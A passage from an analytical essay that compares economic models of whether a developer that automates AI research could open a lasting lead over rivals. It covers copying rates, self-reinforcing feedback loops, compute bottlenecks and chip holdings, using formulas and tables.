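| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The calendar lag grows throughout. After ten years, the meek developer has reached the level that the frontier developer passed after about five, so it is nearly five years behind. The lag matters less and less on this measure only because the frontier developer improved so little in its last five years. Real rivals would do better than the meek developer because they also increase their spending.

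Gundlach and colleagues accept that a small gap in loss might still be a large gap in ability. They think models converge because they all learn to predict the same fixed body of human writing. An AI that learns from data it generates, or by trial and error, may have no such common limit. A slight advantage may also decide a contest. And they find that the larger developer keeps its advantage for longer when a task has several steps that must all go right.

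A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the gap always closes in the end on a measure with a ceiling, provided both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly. Increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^40 units raises it (in base 10) from 1.3 to 1.6.

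They illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. The correct share cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model eventually becomes almost as useful to her as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can complete reliably. Tasks can always get longer, so he keeps benefiting from a bigger model. Epoch AI's index resembles his measure more than hers. It rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so a developer whose compute grew faster than its rivals' would move further ahead on it every year.

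*Meek Models* assumes that better algorithms reach both developers at once, and automated research also undermines that assumption. If the leader's AI discovers better algorithms and the leader keeps them secret, the gap still closes on a measure with a ceiling, but perhaps far more slowly. The paper's argument is therefore most convincing for tasks that a model can do well enough that further improvement adds little, such as translating a letter, and weaker for AI research, where a better researcher may always be worth having.

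### Whether followers try harder

Economists have found reasons to expect a follower to put more effort into innovation than the leader. In a model that Jennifer Reinganum published in 1983, a leading company that invents something better mostly replaces its own sales, while a company behind it can take customers from everyone. Josh Lerner's 1997 study of the disk-drive industry, where customers wanted the drive that stored the most data in a given space, also found that companies trailing the leader tended to innovate more.

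Other evidence suggests that the winner of a patent race innovates more afterwards. Models of such races also imply that companies far behind tend to give up. The race would then stay close when the lead is small, and a large lead would tend to last, with no clear line between small and large. If automated research opened a gap of two years, some investors might stop funding the companies behind, and the gap would grow because fewer companies were trying to close it.

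AI also differs from disk drives in that a better AI researcher helps its maker design the next one, whereas a better drive gave its maker little such help. The leader in AI therefore has a reason to keep investing even if it wins no new customers.

### Two leads that eroded

Sytsma points out that the great technological leads of the past have all eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorized the designs, left for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, long after other countries had built their own textile industries.

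American engineers invented the transistor in 1947 and the integrated circuit in 1958. In 1970 the American company Intel began selling the first successful DRAM chip, the type computers still use for main memory. Japanese companies took over most of the DRAM market in the early 1980s, and Intel left it in 1985. American chipmakers regained first place in total chip sales during the 1990s, partly by concentrating on processors, so a country can also regain a lead it has lost.

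Neither technology could design a better version of itself, so Slater, for example, was copying spinning frames that changed slowly. If AI does the research, the leader's methods may be out of date by the time a rival has copied them. The rival's AI could also speed up the copying, for instance by working out a method from a few published hints. But to keep the lag from growing, it would have to speed up copying as much as the leader's AI speeds up invention.

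Chips are the closer comparison, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and the American lead in memory eroded anyway. Yudkowsky answers that a faster computer for checking chip designs helps much less than engineers who think twice as fast. People still did most of the design work, and they could take what they knew to another company or country. A developer whose researchers are AI systems would not lose them that way, although anyone who stole the model's weights would get all of them at once.

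A lead can also matter before it erodes. Yudkowsky describes the American military advantage as decisive during the four years when no other country had nuclear weapons.

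## The view that it depends on feedback and diffusion

Copying ended Britain's lead in machinery and America's in memory chips, but a leader whose AI does the research might improve too quickly for rivals to copy it. Sytsma models copying and AI-driven improvement together to find out when each outweighs the other. He says an economy has a "decisive economic advantage" once its lead keeps widening by itself and the follower can no longer close it in time to matter.

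The term echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but it describes wealth, and a much richer country may still be unable to force its will on others. Whether a country has the advantage depends more on whether the gap is growing or closing than on how large it is. An economy 10% richer than its rival may have a decisive advantage if the gap is growing, while one twice as rich has none if the gap is closing.

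### Three gaps that affect one another

Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap *x* measures how productive each economy's methods and AI systems are. The deployment gap *z* measures how widely each uses AI, and the hardware gap *h* how many chips, data centres and power plants each has to run it on. All three are logarithms, so 0 means the two economies are level, 0.7 means the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 means a hundred times. With slightly simplified symbols, the gaps change each year as follows:

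change in technology gap = *φ* + *λ* × *x* + *β* × (*z* or *h*, whichever is smaller)

change in deployment gap = *ξ* + *ρ* × *x* − *d* × *z* − *τ* × (*z* − *h*)

change in hardware gap = *ψ* + *μ* × *y* − *k* × *h*

The first term in each line is the leader's head start, which lasts from three months to two years and then fades. *β* is how much an economy learns from using AI, *ρ* is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and *μ* is the share of an income advantage that goes into more hardware. The income gap *y* is roughly the technology gap plus the deployment gap. The follower closes the deployment gap at rate *d* by adopting AI, and the hardware gap at rate *k* by building data centres. The term with *τ* applies only when *z* is larger than *h*, because an economy cannot run more AI than its chips allow.

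The most important parameter is *λ*, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If *λ* is negative, knowledge spreads and the gap closes, halving every five years at −0.14, for example. If *λ* is positive, the gap widens because the leader uses its better AI to make further improvements that the follower cannot match. Within the ranges Sytsma considers, any positive *λ* makes the gaps grow without limit, however small the head start.

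The gaps can also widen when *λ* is negative. Write *c* for the rate at which the technology gap would then close. In the deployment loop, wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI attracts more use. With enough hardware, the loop wins if

*β* × *ρ* > *c* × *d*

If both gaps would otherwise close at 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is only 0.04, and *β* and *ρ* need only be a little above 0.2 each. This looks easy to satisfy, but the economy soon runs short of chips as it uses more AI. A third loop then takes over, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses more AI and learns more from it. That loop wins if

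*β* × *μ* > *c* × (*k* − *μ*)

Suppose the technology gap closes at 0.15 a year and the hardware gap at 0.2. If *μ* is 0.05, roughly equivalent to investing 5% of national income in AI infrastructure every year, the reinvestment loop outpaces diffusion when *β* is above 0.45. If *μ* is 0.01, *β* would have to be almost 3, well above Sytsma's range, which stops at 1. For comparison, he estimates that global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was a few tenths of a percent of world output. For whole economies, the loop would therefore need investment close to a wartime scale.

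### The loops inside companies

AI companies already run versions of both loops. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a system that releases each new chatbot to the public and trains the next one on the millions of conversations that result. But that system is designed to make chatbots more engaging, which doesn't necessarily make them better at AI research.

*Echo* (2026) argues more broadly that as the underlying models become alike, the advantage will go to whoever learns most from real use, because professional work exposes an AI agent to unusual requests and internal business rules that never appear on the internet. A better agent then attracts more professionals, who provide more of this data. That would help a leader with many customers even if its rivals could copy its algorithms. Having many customers would help less with automated research, because a company's own engineers provide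 much of the relevant experience.

OpenAI describes the reinvestment loop as its business plan. According to its post *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, better models bring more users, whose payments buy more compute for the next models, and "The cycle compounds." OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* lists real-world feedback as another benefit of having more users. It also mentions that OpenAI had just cut the price of a GPT-5.6 model. Lower prices may bring in more users, but when competition forces prices down, customers keep some of the money that would have bought chips.

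### What rivals fail to copy

For negative values of *λ*, Sytsma relies on studies of how quickly research loses its value, which typically assume about 15% a year. No such history exists for positive values, so he calculates an upper limit from Eth and Davidson's estimates. They have software doubling in efficiency every six months, which is growth of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Then

*λ* = *θ* × *s* × (*m* − 1) × 1.4

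Here *m* is the research speed-up, counting software progress only, and *s* is the share of software progress that matters for the technology gap. *θ* is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy. Sytsma takes *m* = 4, *s* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.25, which gives about 0.53 a year, and rounds it down to 0.5. With *s* kept at 0.5, other values give:

| Speed-up *m* | Rivals copy everything (*θ* = 0) | Rivals copy 90% (*θ* = 0.1) | Rivals copy 75% (*θ* = 0.25) | Rivals copy half (*θ* = 0.5) |
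|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 4 times | 0 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 6 times | 0 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.75 |

On the conditional view, the leader's advantage depends on the size of the speed-up multiplied by the share of it that rivals don't copy. A sixfold speed-up that rivals mostly copy gives the leader no more advantage than a twofold speed-up that they half copy, and if rivals copy everything, even an enormous speed-up gives it none. The view is attractive because someone who expects fast automation and someone who expects fast copying can both be right.

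The weak point is *θ*. Sytsma has some evidence for *s*, from research attributing 40–60% of AI progress to better algorithms, but he simply assumes that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the speed-up. The formula also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If a rival has too, the leader's advantage is the difference between their speed-ups. With the leader at four times the old pace and the rival at three times, the formula would give 0.18 instead of 0.53.

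### Four thousand simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in about 20% of the runs. The length of the head start hardly affected that share, but it did affect how far apart the two economies ended up. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow-moving investment, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start and fast-moving investment. To open a gap that large over two decades, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

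Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Those runs took about ten years to reach it, and the quickest took about three. Of the other 82 runs that reached the gap, 80 did so through reinvestment in hardware and two through the deployment loop. The 82 runs took a median of about 14.5 years.

Sytsma concludes that decisive advantages "do not require exceptional assumptions", but this conclusion depends heavily on his choice of range for *λ*. He draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs, or 2,500, assume that the technology gap feeds on itself. Of these, 1,942, or nearly four in five, reached a 100-fold income gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the roughly 1,500 other runs. Someone who put the chance of self-reinforcing technology at 20% would expect a 100-fold gap in about a fifth of runs instead of half.

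The 80% of runs in which the gaps do not close include some very mild cases. About 28% of all runs count as a decisive advantage for the leader even though the gap never reaches 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader in these runs is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. The gap may be growing, but it is hard to see why the follower would be unable to respond.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial" it tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment" it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred within the 20 years:

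| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that the follower should act early, because the same policy works better on a smaller gap. Even then, strong denial prevented only about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps when technology was self-reinforcing.

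But "strong" denial lowers *λ* by only 0.06, in a range that goes up to 0.50, so it turns a positive *λ* negative in about 12% of cases. In the formula for *λ*, with a fourfold speed-up, this has about the same effect as raising the share of the leader's gains that rivals copy from 75% to 78%. Raising that share from 75% to 90% would lower *λ* by more than 0.3, but Sytsma did not simulate anything that large. His results show that small measures fail against a powerful feedback loop, but not that rivals would be helpless once one had started.

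### A faster pace or a gap that feeds on itself

A deeper problem is that Sytsma enters a constant gain as *λ*, which the model multiplies by the size of the gap. The formula for *λ* starts from the difference between two growth rates. At four times the old pace, the leader's software improves by 5.6 a year and the follower's by 1.4. Half of that difference matters for the technology gap, and a quarter of that half remains after copying, so the leader gains about 0.53 a year on its rival, whether it is 10% ahead or ten times ahead. A constant gain belongs in the model as *φ*, the leader's head start.

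The two give the same result only when the gap happens to equal 1, which means the leader is 2.7 times as far along. Starting from a leader that is about 10% ahead, they quickly part ways:

| Years | Leader's technology with a constant gain | Leader's technology with a gap that feeds on itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 times the follower's | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 15 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 210 times | 190 million times |

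The substitution therefore understates the lead for the first several years and then overstates it absurdly. It also changes what happens when the follower automates its own research. If the follower does so after two years and reaches the same pace, the constant gain stops. By then it has nearly tripled the leader's technological advantage, which can then only shrink as knowledge spreads. A compounding gap keeps growing even after the follower has automated. The formula does not justify this continued growth, yet almost all of the 100-fold gaps depend on it.

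A gap can widen on its own, but only if progress speeds up as technology improves. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same steady rate, it stays eight times as large. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the American economy grows faster, and the British one eventually becomes a negligible fraction of its size.

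For AI, whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, Eth and Davidson's measure of the returns to software research. Suppose two developers have both automated their research, have the same chips and copy nothing from each other. The formula for their doubling times implies that the gap between them feeds on itself at a rate of

*λ* = pace of software progress × (1 − 1/*r*)

At a pace of 5.6 a year and *r* = 1.2, *λ* is 0.93, which is above Sytsma's upper limit. At *r* = 1 it is zero, and at *r* = 0.8 it is −1.4, so the gap halves in six months even without any copying. Sytsma's range for *λ* could therefore be reasonable even though his calculation does not support it. But however large the speed-up, *λ* is positive only if returns to research (*r*) are above 1, and Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 includes values above and below that.

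### How quickly copying closes the gap

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower in order to study whether the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Gan's follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap every month. The further ahead the leader is, the more there is to copy. If both do their own research at a steady pace, the gap settles at

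final gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) / *δ*

The earlier example of a leader that gains 2 points a month and a rival four months behind fits this if the rival's own research adds 1.2 points and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. The leader then doubles its pace:

| Leader's pace | Rival's own pace | Share of gap copied each month | Final gap | Final lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | 1.2 points | 10% | 8 points | 4 months |
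| 4 points a month | 1.2 points | 10% | 28 points | 7 months |
| 4 points a month | 2.4 points | 10% | 16 points | 4 months |
| 4 points a month | 1.2 points | 5% | 56 points | 14 months |

Even a rival that never automates stops falling behind once the gap reaches 28 points, because it then copies enough each month to match the leader's progress. If it copies 10% of the gap each month, it settles at no more than ten months behind, however fast the leader moves. But the gap in points has no such limit. If the leader gained 40 points a month, a rival ten months behind would be 400 points behind.

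This is Sytsma's first equation with a negative *λ* and a head start that never fades, which represents a constant difference in pace. Sytsma acknowledges in a note that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, gaps that grow without limit in his model would instead level off at a very large size.

The two models differ widely on how fast copying closes the gap. In Gan's model, it closes 10.6% of the gap each month, which would halve the gap in six and a half months if nothing else changed. In Sytsma's model, halving the gap takes a little over two years at the fastest. Part of the difference is that Sytsma's technology gap covers the whole economy, where new methods spread more slowly than between AI laboratories. Neither figure measures copying at the frontier. Gan worked backwards from a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader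 that stopped completely. The follower would need the extra time because there is less to copy as the gap closes, so it has to do more of its own research.

Gan's rate of copying, about 1.3 a year, and the feedback formula give a rough idea of what a runaway lead would take. Suppose both developers have automated and software is improving at four times its old pace. The gap widens if feedback adds to it faster than copying removes it, which requires *r* to be above a certain value. That value is higher if extra researchers get in one another's way, as they do in Davidson and Houlden's simulations. The last column uses their middle assumption of 0.3 for this effect:

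| Speed of copying | *r* needed if extra researchers are fully useful | *r* needed if they get in one another's way |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's rate | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Half of Gan's rate | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of *r* is 1.2. On these numbers, a leader would usually fail to pull away from a rival that copied at Gan's rate, but might if it kept enough of its work secret. Doubling the pace of progress has the same effect as halving the speed of copying. The thresholds are approximate because Gan measures capability on an index, while *r* refers to software efficiency.

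Copying may slow down as AI research is automated. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay, a reader argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AI systems did the research, because humans would no longer hold the important secrets and AI systems would be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people. The reader also expects a leader with better AI to be much harder to hack. If so, *θ* would rise as automation advanced, and the leader would benefit from both faster research and slower copying.

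A laggard may also catch up without copying. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' old and new models in separate skill categories. When an old model was 10 points below its developer's usual standard in some category, the next one was on average less than 4 points below. The strength of the best rival in that category made no detectable difference. Developers seem to improve most where they are weak, perhaps because easier gains remain there, rather than because they have a strong rival to learn from. But a developer could improve in its weak categories and still fall further behind overall.

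### From economies to companies

Sytsma's two economies have no trade and no third parties, which makes it easier for one to outgrow the other. Forethought considers an America with a quarter of world output. Even if larger economies grew faster, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow America. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or group of allies would first need more than half of world output, and Forethought thinks it would then have to make a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German manufacturer, for example, could use American AI to build better robots, and both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them would be in Germany.

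A single company would find it easier than a country to keep its technology to itself, because it can decide not to sell. But its lead is more fragile in other ways, since its researchers can join a competitor across town, and its rivals buy chips from the same suppliers and operate under the same laws. So *θ* could be small between two American companies and large between the United States and China.

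The reinvestment loop also works differently for a company, which can raise money against its expected earnings, while an economy pays for data centres out of what it produces. Forethought describes how a company that automated research first might use a temporary lead in algorithms to buy up most of the world's AI compute, either because its demonstrations attracted more investment or because it could get more out of each chip. Its lead would then last even after rivals had learned the algorithms. Sytsma's model doesn't include this possibility, because the leader gets more hardware only by having a higher income.

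Sytsma also assumes that every AI system reliably does what its operators want. A leader in his model never loses control of its AI or has to slow its research to check whether it can trust the AI systems doing the work. Such checks would lower *m*, and the follower could use the time to catch up.

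## Whether computing power limits the leader's speed-up

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, which takes chips. A company with a million AI researchers might come up with promising changes to its training method every hour, then wait weeks to find out which work. Automation would then speed up the leader less than expected from its number of researchers, and rivals would have more time to copy each advance. But chips would also become more valuable, and a data centre is much harder to copy than a training method.

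### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists have a standard formula for production from two inputs when one can partly replace the other. They call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research. Let *L* be research labour, whether people or AI systems do it, and *K* the compute available for experiments, with both set to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, then

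pace of software progress = (½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The exponent *ρ* describes how well one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is below zero, labour and compute are complements, like drivers and lorries. After a certain point, hiring more drivers without buying lorries moves no more goods. When *ρ* is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. At zero, the pace is the square root of *K* × *L*.

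Now keep compute fixed and let labour grow without limit. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so

ceiling = (½)^(1/*ρ*) = 2^(−1/*ρ*)

At *ρ* = −1, endless labour can only double the pace. At −0.2 it can raise the pace 32-fold, and at zero or above there is no ceiling. The table shows how many times faster than today software would improve with more researchers and the same chips:

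| Exponent *ρ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 320 | 320,000 | none |

If *ρ* is below about −0.33, even unlimited researchers could not produce the eightfold jump in Davidson and Houlden's middle scenario. A developer near its ceiling would also gradually slow down, because improvements get harder to find and it could no longer increase its effective effort.

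A ceiling on the speed-up doesn't rule out a large lead, though. At *ρ* = −0.2, a leader with a thousand times today's research labour would improve its software ten times as fast as before. In four months it would make more than three years of software progress at the old pace, which might be enough to open a large lead.

### Borrowing a number from factories

Epoch AI raised the compute objection in a post that Davidson quotes. It knew of no good estimate of *ρ* for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings on the speed-up from about 2 to 100 times.

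Davidson thinks these figures are weak evidence about AI research. The studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times.

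He also points out that capital limits production less over decades than from one year to the next, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. A factory may need years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

By his own rough ranking, his most important argument is that there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work. In the formula, progress stalls if either labour or compute runs short. But a laboratory without enough chips for large experiments might extrapolate from small ones, or improve the software built around its existing models. A shortage of compute would stop an explosion only if it blocked every route.

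Davidson also finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible. At *ρ* = −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers joining a laboratory today would make its software improve less than six times as fast. Yet they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, choose better ideas to test and optimise every part of the software. He thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. These are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

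Davidson adds that within this range the exact value matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate its importance, since the formula's results for −0.2 and 0 already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold. His overall forecast is more cautious, giving a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

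### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship at AI companies themselves. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, pay, research compute and the rental price of chips.

They reasoned that when chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that can replace staff with chips will buy much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. It gives the exponent directly:

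*ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, *σ*, is above 1, limited compute puts no ceiling on the speed-up. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes *ρ* about 0.6.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those runs keep growing. If the price of computation halves while the largest run needs ten times as much computation, an experiment at one-hundredth of that run's size costs five times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis, replacing a company's raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. This time they estimated *σ* at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers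 add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The two answers differ because they measure the price of compute in different units. The price of raw computation was falling while companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if compute could replace staff. But if compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, its price was rising, even relative to pay. Companies would still spend a growing share on it if they could not do without those experiments.

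Both estimates are shaky. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the near-zero result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI that year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

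The result for raw compute depends on how chip prices are calculated. With another method, *σ* falls from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the two results qualitatively similar, but the second puts *σ* below 1 and implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace. A ceiling that high would hardly matter at first, although it would eventually stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu also work out when progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If *σ* is above 1, the returns to software research only need to be above 1. If *σ* is exactly 1 and labour and computing power have equal weight, the returns have to be above 2, because research effort grows only half as fast as labour. If *σ* is below 1, progress would keep accelerating only if it would do so with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI help, which they find fairly implausible.

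### Whether small experiments are enough

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model. Davidson argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips.

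A sceptic would answer that only experiments near the frontier matter. Davidson replies that for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it did not.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might get better at it. But small experiments may become less informative as frontier models grow. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

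Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the sceptics some support. To explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, they trained small models with and without individual improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 22-fold gain in efficiency, but the improvements combined gave only about an eightfold gain.

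They then compared two designs at several sizes. One was the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, and the other was the transformer, which has since replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of compute that went into a typical notable model in 2023:

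| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

About 88% of the total gain, counted in doublings, comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with scale. For someone training very small models, the decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates from the same research that put progress in the main phase of training at 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about an 8-fold gain for the small developer and a 98-fold gain for the large one.

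These results weaken Davidson's reply about the past decade. Algorithmic progress may have stayed steady because developers kept using more compute, in which case it is little evidence of what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that is better only at scale is hard to recognise in a small experiment, so a laboratory without much compute might discard an advance as important as the transformer.

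However, this evidence requires a long extrapolation from small models. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards, and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The team did not test improvements made after 2023, including those in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from trial and error. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had looked for a growing advantage at scale in the published results of past models and found a negligible effect. Gundlach's team compared designs under controlled conditions, which tests the difference between them better but covers far fewer models.

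Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large models. In their extreme example of what that could mean, better algorithms help only until their quality matches the available training compute. After that point, the leader's AI researchers can still invent better algorithms, but its models stop improving until it gets more chips.

They also suggest a more hopeful reading for a company short of chips. Developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for other methods. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small training runs.

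### Chips for the researchers themselves

Automated AI researchers are programs, so the supply of chips limits their work even when they run no experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this limit on its own. As AI learns to do more research tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more of them, so each task gets less computation. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if the computation needed to run AI also falls quickly enough.

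Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient to run, barely more than the factor of 2 that acceleration requires. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations, but he doesn't treat this as a probability because his input ranges are wide and the data are noisy. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. He leaves out experiments and training runs, so the full limit from compute would be tighter than the one he models.

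Coding agents at OpenAI already use chips that could otherwise run experiments to test the agents' ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Better AI or more chips

A shortage of compute makes a lead in algorithms less useful and a lead in chips more useful. Suppose two developers have both automated their research and have a thousand times today's research labour. One then makes its AI researchers ten times as productive on the same chips. The other gets twice as many chips, so it can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. The formula gives these speeds, as multiples of today's pace:

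| Exponent *ρ* | Developer with better AI researchers | Developer with more chips |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| −0.2 | 15 | 21 |
| −0.1 | 36 | 35 |
| 0 | 100 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 3,200 | 650 |

At −0.1, doubling the chips and improving the AI tenfold help about equally. Below that, doubling the chips helps more. In that case, rivals could easily overtake a leader that had a clever research system but ordinary data centres, whereas a leader with the most chips would keep its advantage even after rivals had copied its algorithms, especially if the best algorithms worked only at large scale.

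No American company had an overwhelming advantage in chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates how much compute each developer used for research, training and customers together, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Central estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
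| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic. If chips were the only limit and both companies devoted the same share to research, OpenAI would move at most about one and a half times as fast as Anthropic. Which company has more compute could also change quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. The ceilings in the formula assume a fixed stock of chips, so at such growth rates they rise every year too.

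Most of the world's AI compute is outside these laboratories. The five together used about 6 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of roughly 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million. DeepMind used only about a third as many. If Google gave DeepMind all its chips, DeepMind would have almost three times as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent the rest. Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers, and could in principle keep more chips for itself if compute came to determine who leads.

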